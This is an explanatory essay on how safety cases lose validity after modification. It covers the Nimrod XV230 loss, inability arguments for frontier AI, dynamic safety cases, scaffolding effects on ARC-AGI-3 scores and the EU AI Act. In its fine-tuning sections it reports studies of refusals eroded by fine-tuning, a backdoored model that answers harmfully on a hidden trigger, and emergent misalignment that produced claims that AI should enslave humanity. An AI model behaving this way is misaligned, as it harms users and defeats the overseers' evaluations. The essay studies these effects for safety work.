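A safety case makes a top-level claim about the whole system. This claim is usually too broad to test, so the writers divide it into sub-claims and support each with evidence. They also have to explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together establish the top-level claim. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, official British guidance that draws heavily on the work of Tim Kelly of the University of York, warns that people often neglect this explanation and instead collect test reports, leaving the reader to work out what the reports prove.

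The argument also needs a context (where and how people will use the system) and assumptions (what the authors take for granted). Suppose a company writes a short safety case for a warehouse robot:

- **Top claim:** the robot will not run into staff.
- **Sub-claim 1:** it detects a person at least 3 metres away. The evidence is a set of sensor trials.
- **Sub-claim 2:** it stops within 1 metre. The evidence is a set of brake tests.
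- **Assumption:** the floor is dry.
- **Context:** one warehouse, with loads of up to 50 kilograms.

The company later extends the robot's route into a cold store, where the floor is wet and the robot needs 4 metres to stop. An auditor who rechecked every sensor trial and brake test would find no mistake in them, yet the robot can now hit someone. A procedure that looks only for changes to the machine would also miss the problem, because the robot itself is unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, states more generally that old evidence cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

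Whoever plans the new route can look up the assumption about the floor if the company wrote it down, but if only the test engineer knew about it, the planner depends on that engineer still working there.

The Military Aviation Authority also distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report. The safety case is the whole argument with all its evidence, and it has to change with the system. The report summarises the safety case at one point in time, so a 2020 report may accurately record what engineers believed then but be little help to someone operating the system now.

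### Three modifications to the Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land, killing all 14 people on board.

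The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies design flaws from three different decades.

In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying hot air to start the engines. It ran through a bay next to a fuel tank. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit supplied by the same duct, so the duct was now routinely hot during flight. In about 1989, the company installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, a tank could overflow through a valve just ahead of the bay. The fuel could run along the outside of the aircraft and seep back in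 through joints further aft.

Engineers had first added air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War. The Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)* records that the Ministry of Defence asked about it on 13 April 1982 and that a Nimrod with a refuelling probe flew 14 days later. But the review blames the permanent installation, made about seven years later, so wartime haste cannot be the whole explanation.

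Haddon-Cave concluded that the most likely cause of the fire was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct. The next most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes. The Military Aviation Authority adds that there is at least an even chance that nothing broke. The valve and the duct may both have been working as designed.

Engineers call this kind of danger a *zonal hazard*, because it depends on what equipment shares a space. Modifications are especially likely to create such hazards or to undermine an earlier analysis of them. The AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before zonal analysis was established, and that modifications or changes of use may have invalidated the analyses that do exist. An engineer could have tested the Nimrod's refuelling equipment thoroughly, found that it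 delivered fuel as required, and still missed the hazard, because finding it required asking where spilled fuel would go and whether anything there would be hot.

### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The three modifications were already in place, so the safety case had to describe the aircraft as modified.

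It failed to do this in several places, as the Military Aviation Authority sets out:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use routinely throughout flight |
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
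| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The first row describes an aircraft closer to the Nimrod of 1969 than to the one British Aerospace modified in 1979. An RAF engineer could probably have corrected it at once. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The full version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

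BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the duct. The review found that when the company handed over the work in 2004, it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

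"Tolerable" was a threshold because it determined whether anyone had to do more about the hazard. The Ministry of Defence set the category, and its own project team decided that H73 belonged in it while trying to finish overdue work on a tight budget. Reading thresholds as fixed limits doesn't protect against this, because a limit holds only if whoever compares the system with it has looked at the system.

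### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in these failures commonly assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

The belief had some basis, since long service does reveal faults and a design that regularly killed crews would not have lasted. But the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of the 30 years. The RAF also used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while repeatedly postponing its retirement. The early years therefore provided little evidence about the risk of a fire that could start only if fuel overflowed during refuelling.

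Even an accident-free record in the right configuration can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose crews had refuelled Nimrods in the air 1,000 times without a fire. If the chance of a fire were one in 330 per refuelling, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that record. An operator needs far more experience than this to rule out a rare disaster.

The Nimrod's service record also had flaws. Crews had seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling, and in November 2004 the duct of another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. The review called the rupture a missed "wake up call". Each incident that ended without disaster could make the next one seem less alarming. People who rely on a service record therefore have to count near misses as well as crashes.

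### Which failures came from modification

BAE Systems and the project team wrote the Nimrod's safety case after the last of the three modifications, and it was wrong when they finished it. It is therefore a poor example of a safety case that nobody kept up to date, though it is often cited as one. More frequent revisions by the same people, working in the same way, might have produced more errors.

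Much of what Haddon-Cave criticised would be bad practice even for an unmodified aircraft. An adviser should read a report before approving it, engineers should check that a fire suppression system exists before relying on it, and a customer should ask what an "Open" hazard means. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He had hindsight, but the reports of leaks and spilled fuel were available at the time.

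Engineers created the Nimrod's hazard by modifying the aircraft. A 1979 change kept a duct hot for longer, which became more dangerous when a 1989 change gave the aircraft a new way to spill fuel. Similarly, new software on the 737 MAX made an old sensor more important. In both cases, reviewers needed to examine the unmodified parts near the change or connected to it, as well as the parts that engineers had altered.

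As with the 737's sensors, a service record is good evidence only about parts that keep doing the same job. Engineers could use the record of the Nimrod's first 20 years to estimate how quickly its wings wear out, but not to show that permanent refuelling equipment is safe beside a hot duct.

### The inability argument

The AI developer in the opening story released its model because the model scored below a threshold for hacking skill. A safety case for this decision would probably use an *inability argument*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current system: the system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries.

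In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set out the reasoning for a safety case about hacking. A developer who follows the template starts with *risk models*, which describe how an attacker might use the AI model to do damage. From these the developer derives *proxy tasks*, tests that stand in for real attacks because evaluators cannot carry those out. The developer then defines the evaluation settings, such as the model's tools and number of attempts, and connects the results to the safety case's claim.

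In the opening story, the company gave its model further training on security reports, let it run code and search the web, and opened it to anyone with an email address. Each change affects a different part of the argument:

| Claim | After further training | With code and web search | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the serious ways to misuse the model | Probably still holds | In doubt, because the model can now act on other computers | In doubt, because the company no longer knows its users |
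| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not help with a real attack | Probably still holds | In doubt, because tools may make up for a missing skill | Holds for one attempt, but perhaps not for thousands |
| Evaluators gave the model as much help as real users could | In doubt, unless they tried similar training | Fails, unless they gave it similar tools | In doubt, because some new users may be more skilled |
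| The model failed the tasks | True of the old version | True of the model without tools | Still true |

None of the three changes makes the evidence in the bottom row false. A company that reviewed its safety case by checking whether the test results were accurate would therefore find nothing wrong after any of them.

Further training undermines the test results most directly, because they come from a model the company no longer offers. The company has to test again unless the evaluators had already trained the old model on similar reports.

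Tools can also undermine a safety case in subtler ways. Suppose a proxy task requires the model to write a program that exploits a known flaw in a web server. The model fails, and the company concludes that the model could not help an attacker with that step. Once the model can search the web, it may find such a program that someone else has already written. The model would still fail if evaluators repeated the task without web access, but the attack no longer requires the skill that the task measured.

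A wider release doesn't change the model's skill, but it can multiply the number of attempts. Suppose the model completes a difficult step of an attack once in every 1,000 tries. Evaluators who try 100 times will see no success about 90 per cent of the time, and may reasonably report that the model failed. If the public tries 100,000 times, about 100 attempts will succeed. The company could accept the original result when it had a few hundred known customers, but it needs many more trials, or a different argument, before opening the model to everyone.

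How much of a safety case the company must redo after a change depends largely on the context it described at the start. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case that assumes widespread deployment, with many users who can interact with the system in an open-ended way. Such a case is harder to make, but a later increase in the number of users weakens it less. Assuming a few hundred vetted customers makes the work easier at first, but the company then has to rebuild part of the case whenever it relaxes the vetting. A developer that expects to open its model to the public within a year may save work by making the harder case first.

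An inability argument also fails completely if the retrained model passes the proxy tasks. The company cannot repair it by adjusting a number and has to replace it with another argument, for example that its safeguards would stop an attacker from using the skill. Neither paper presents its example as enough to justify a release. The template is a proof of concept, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* does not claim that its sketch would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

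### Dynamic safety cases

Tracing a change through four claims by hand takes an afternoon, but a real safety case may have hundreds of claims, and an AI developer may change its product every few weeks. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated alternative. It adapts methods from the self-driving car industry and uses the hacking template as its worked example.

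In their system, the developer writes claims in a form that software can check and links each one to its evidence. Suppose the developer claims that version 3 of a model completes fewer than 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and links this claim to the test results. When the developer releases version 4, the software finds no results for that version and marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. An engineer can then see which parts of the argument need attention without rereading all of it.

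The developer also monitors indicators, measurements that show whether a claim or assumption still holds in use. For the assumption that customers are known businesses, an indicator might be the share of accounts whose owners the developer has failed to identify. For the claim that the model cannot help attackers, it might be the number of confirmed attacks that involved the model. Each indicator has a threshold, and rules determine when crossing it requires the developer to revise the safety case. Those rules should also cover what happens to the model in the meantime. Otherwise the public may keep using the model for two months while the developer revises a safety case that no longer supports its use.

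Each indicator therefore triggers a review. Earlier cases showed that a trigger alone does not give the reviewer a standard for judging the change. Here the claim attached to the indicator can provide one, because it states what must be true for the system to be safe enough. If the claim requires the system to complete fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks and version 4 completes 7 per cent, the reviewer knows both that a review is due and that the claim has failed.

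A developer could still make the warning disappear by rewriting the claim to allow 10 per cent. To prevent this, the company would have to treat weakening the claim as a modification and require the same approval that the original claim needed. Similarly, the NRC lets operators use up some margins but not change the limits on their own.

Such a system could have caught several problems with the Nimrod. Linking the claim about fire suppression to a current list of the aircraft's equipment would have shown that the suppression equipment did not exist. An indicator for fuel leaks would have crossed almost any sensible threshold. If the estimate of one leak in a million hours applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce a leak every fortnight. A rule to reopen H73 after any duct failure would have applied when the duct on XV227 ruptured, almost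 two years before the accident.

But no software could have flagged the missing claim about the overflow valve. Experience in service had already shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further aft, but the safety case did not list this as a hazard near the duct. The software would therefore have had no claim to link to evidence or monitor. The AI equivalent is a risk model that the developer has left out. Software can check that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, but people have to judge whether those are the right tasks, and seeing many supported claims may make them less likely to question the choice.

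Later work has mostly developed the idea in theory. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots, the highest of which requires a robot to remain trustworthy under controlled change. The levels are a suggestion for researchers and standards bodies, not a certification scheme. In September 2026, OpenAI said safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue.

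### The danger of paperwork

Constantly revising a safety case could easily become a routine of updating documents to satisfy an auditor. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases were often long, obscure and written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and that audits checked the process instead of the argument. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

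Automation might make this worse. Kelly warned that elaborate diagrams of an argument can dazzle people into overconfidence, and a display that turns green when a file is present could have the same effect. An engineer who has to clear 40 warnings before a release may look for whichever files clear them fastest.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases, and told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" if people used them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and to keep them short, easy to understand and focused on the worst hazards. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for ways the aircraft might be dangerous instead of trying to prove that it was safe.

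This is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork, because someone has to judge after every modification whether the old evidence still applies, with or without a document. A mechanic who knows that the duct is hot all the time can correct that judgment if the reasons for it are written down briefly, but not if they are only in a project manager's head or in a report that nobody opens. At an AI developer, the engineers who connect models to new tools and the staff who read misuse reports are in the mechanic's position. They need to see the assumptions, and be able to challenge them, before the company changes the product.

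The answer is weaker when the people writing the safety case have something to gain. A company that writes its own will know its product better than a consultant would, but it also wants to release the product. The Ministry of Defence both operates and regulates its aircraft, but it now separates the two roles. Commanders responsible for flying own the safety case, and the Military Aviation Authority, created in 2010 after the review, regulates them. The Authority's manual stresses that the people who examine a safety case need the skill to find what is wrong with it, which is a different skill from writing one. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, but it did not read the reports, so its role was no better than having no adviser.

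## What fine-tuning and scaffolding do to an evaluated AI model

When the company in the opening story trained its model further and gave it tools, several claims in its inability argument came into doubt, but nobody knew how much the model had changed. In experiments on real models, new scaffolding mostly affected what the models could do, while ordinary fine-tuning mostly affected what they were willing to do.

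### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model: 62.7 per cent with one harness (scaffolding) and 99.9 per cent with another. The model was the same, but the harnesses gave it different kinds of memory. Under the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

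OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

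The two headline scores for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The lower score comes from "max" effort and the higher one from "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
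| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

An evaluator who measured the second harness's 36-point benefit at max effort and added it to the low-effort score would predict 53 per cent, but the actual score was 98 per cent. Better memory also cut the cost of the max-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000.

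News reports made the comparison harder to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. NRC staff objected when reactor operators made the same mistake by comparing results from two different calculation methods.

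ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between companies and the other harness shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. The second score matters more for a safety threshold, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best. If a developer had set a limit of 80 per cent on a test like this and used only the Standard harness, it would have approved a model that exceeded the limit under settings its customers could switch on. Skill at puzzle games is not dangerous, though, and these scores don't show how far better memory would help a model with hacking.

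### Loops that repeat and loops that build tools

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. It built its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that auditors should watch for this kind of tool-building. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights.)

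A coding agent is an AI model that writes a program, tests it and revises it in a loop. If the agent keeps using the same tools, its progress has to slow down. Suppose its first draft scores 0.6 for quality and the best draft it can produce would score 0.9. All later improvements together can add at most 0.3, however many rounds the agent runs, so the gain from each round must shrink towards zero.

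An agent that rewrites its scaffolding might become able to produce better drafts. For example, a test that fails at random can hide whether a repair works. If the agent writes a script that isolates the fault, then in every later round it can check repairs that it could not check before, although nobody has changed its weights. On this argument, the model still limits how good the drafts can get, but progress towards that limit may come in jumps. The argument assumes that rewriting the scaffolding can extend what an agent can do and that each model has a limit no scaffolding can raise, but nobody has measured either.

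An evaluator can allow for repeated attempts by running the model many times before release, but cannot test it with tools the model has not yet written. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add that AI developers mostly schedule new evaluations around further training, so an agent that rewrites its tools in the meantime may go unexamined.

Their experiments did not test this idea directly. They gave a coding agent up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults, using either a stronger or a weaker Claude model. After each round, the agent received one of three types of feedback: nothing about its previous attempt, a copy of that attempt, or a copy and a list of the tests that still failed. The stronger model solved 85 to 89 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one 44 to 49 per cent, counting a task as solved if at least 60 per cent of its tests passed. The type of feedback made no detectable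 difference.

The choice of model had a larger effect than feedback, the only other factor varied in this experiment, but none of the three types of feedback gave the agent a new tool. The experiment also had only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a feedback effect of the size observed. It is therefore poor evidence that models matter more than scaffolding. The ARC-AGI-3 results are more direct evidence of what scaffolding can do, because they hold the model constant.

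The gains shrank, as the theory predicts. The stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. But the agent stopped working on each task once it was solved, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks, which alone could have produced the decline. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also tended to fall from one saved version to the next. Programmers working before AI tools existed showed the same pattern.

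Adding more agents would not necessarily have helped. More than half of the 30 agents in the experiment failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, so a majority vote would have failed on those tasks too. All 30 used models from one company, and their mistakes overlapped.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose settling the matter by keeping one model fixed while adding abilities one at a time, first running tests, then searching code, and finally writing tools that it keeps for later rounds. They have not run this experiment. ARC Prize's comparison covers only part of it, because its two main harnesses differ in memory and neither lets the model build tools.

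### What an enhancement is worth in computing power

An improvement of 25 points on a puzzle game is hard to compare with one of 10 points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They add an enhancement to a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score. They then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

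Researchers fine-tuned a small model, called Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. OpenAI had used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-3, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing the small model's training computation more than 20 times. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent of the computation that went into the original model.

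| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
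| Searching through possible actions as an agent | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance on some tasks by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. If a rule required a new evaluation only after a fivefold increase in training computation, a developer could add one of these enhancements and get a similar improvement on those tasks without coming close to triggering a review.

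The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their methods. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little for a particular task. For agents, measuring gains in training computation may be meaningless, because a model that cannot open a file would fail a file-handling task however much computation went into training it. The gains are also often narrow, as with a calculator, which helps with arithmetic and little else.

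Later tests on newer models, measured in points, produced very different results. Keeping Sol's earlier reasoning and condensing old messages nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to raise an OpenAI model's score on hacking challenges, such as letting it choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

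Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers handle this uncertainty with a safety buffer, introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. This is like an engineering safety margin, but nobody knows how wide to make it. Suppose a developer considers a score of 80 per cent dangerous on a test like ARC-AGI-3 and acts at 60 per cent to be safe. Astra at high effort would have scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness, below the point at which the developer would act, and 99.9 per cent with the other harness.

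### Ordinary fine-tuning and lost refusals

A business that fine-tunes a model usually wants a more useful assistant and doesn't intend to make it dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of fine-tuning can still make a model less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had both been trained to refuse harmful requests, on widely used public datasets of ordinary questions and answers.

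Before and after the fine-tuning, each model received 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the makers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
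| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ slightly because Qi and colleagues used different standing instructions with each collection.

The models kept their ordinary skills, so they most likely became more willing to use knowledge they already had. The fine-tuning may have made them partly forget their earlier safety training, or the push to be helpful may have worked against it. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a company that retested only a few other categories could have missed much of the damage.

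Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data reduced the rate of harmful answers, in the best case from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca. That version would pass a fixed limit of 20 per cent but clearly fail the as-approved baseline, because it gave more than three times as many harmful answers as the original model.

Retesting catches this kind of accident but may miss deliberate deception. Qi and colleagues also produced a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of the ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 per cent when the requests contained a hidden trigger, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have found little wrong.

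Both models are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Fraser and colleagues later found that safety scores vary after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, which is another reason not to rely on any single before-and-after figure.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect named in its title, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

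The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, ones contrary to its makers' intentions, to questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this pattern *emergent misalignment*.

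The 20 per cent figure probably overstates the usual risk. The researchers chose the questions, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's coding models, according to the 2025 paper's abstract, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

In a control experiment, the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, as a referee noted in the journal's *Peer Review File*. A reviewer who checked training examples in advance, but only for flaws in the code, would therefore struggle to tell a harmful set from a much less harmful one.

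After engineers modify an aircraft, they can start by examining the parts next to or connected to the change. A language model has no equally obvious place to start, because questions about philosophy have no visible connection to computer code. A company that fine-tuned a model for programming and then retested only its programming would have missed the problem.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after fine-tuning varied from one question to another, and that signals inside the model before fine-tuning helped to predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards. If this works for other models and kinds of training, evaluators could use it to decide which questions to retest first. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule, but found no convincing way to teach the model the narrow task equally well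 with less misalignment. The cause of the misalignment remains partly unexplained, and Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when such training will do harm.

### Testing the worst version first

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and alter. Because OpenAI would not be able to recall the weights or retest every version that other people created, Wallace and colleagues at the company had, before the release, made a dangerous version of the larger model and tested it.

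OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They wanted to know whether either version would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology concerns help for novices.

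The main comparison was with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average. In hacking, the extra training produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the model still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

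OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

The biology results also show how easily unwillingness can be mistaken for inability. On one set of questions, the version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored higher than human experts. Some of the overall improvement in biology came from new skill, but much of it came because the model stopped refusing and used a web browser better. A developer who had cited the original zero as evidence that the model lacked the ability would have been badly wrong. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test tasks and was already extensively trained to use tools, which may be why further training added so little.

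OpenAI applied its threshold as a fixed limit to a modification it had not authorised but could foresee. This resembles a change control plan for a medical device, except that OpenAI could neither list the later changes nor control them, so it tested a severe case and relied on most other versions being less capable. This approach is reasonable for assessing skill, but it gives little assurance about behaviour. The insecure-code experiment showed that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, which tests of biology and hacking skills would not necessarily reveal.

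The severe case may also not have been the worst one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolding simple. In hacking, for instance, they had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also considered persistent attackers, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide against a live system.

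Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with other companies' open-weight models and concluded that releasing it would add little risk beyond what those models already posed. This second standard has the same weakness as a chain of predicate medical devices. If every developer adds only a little risk to that of the best available model, the public could eventually have a highly dangerous one even though no single release seemed like a large step. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

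### Which results survived

The experiments can be grouped by what the change did to skill and to behaviour:

| Change | Skill | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Better memory for GPT-6 Astra, at max effort | Score rose by 36 points | Not reported |
| Further rounds of revision with the same tools | Small and shrinking gains | Not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 | Largely unchanged | Harmful answers rose by 12 to 26 points |
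| Training GPT-4o on insecure code | Learned to write flawed code | Misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 20% on selected questions |
| Worst-case training of gpt-oss in biology | Rose on many tests | Refusals almost disappeared |
| Worst-case training of gpt-oss in hacking | No clear change | No refusals on the test tasks even before training |

New scaffolding is therefore the greater danger to a safety case based on the model's inability to cause harm, while ordinary fine-tuning is the greater danger to one based on refusals. A developer still has to retest both capability and behaviour after either kind of change, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that scaffolding can also change behaviour, and the biology training changed both at once.

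The old results held up best where the model already had most of what the modification offered. Training gpt-oss for hacking added little to a model that already used tools and did not refuse the tasks. Extra reasoning added almost nothing to Astra's score once it had a good memory, but that score was also close to 100 per cent, so the test could not have shown much further improvement. Before relying on an old result, a developer needs to check that the original test included something like the new modification and that the score had room to rise.

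## The EU AI Act: when a modified model counts as a new one

A company that fine-tunes its own model can decide when to repeat its tests, but a law that makes retesting compulsory has to specify which changes require it and who is responsible afterwards. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, specifies both, with different rules for AI systems and AI models.

A *high-risk AI system* is a finished product for a sensitive use, such as hiring or border control. The effect of a change on the product determines whether the modified version counts as new. A *general-purpose AI model* is the trained model behind a product, and other companies may build it into thousands of their own products. Modifying one can bring new legal duties, depending mainly on who made the change and how much computation they used.

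### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment* before putting the system on the market. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify its intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

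Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, as does a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The provider's duties therefore pass to the party that knows what it changed, though that party may know little about how the original developer built the system.

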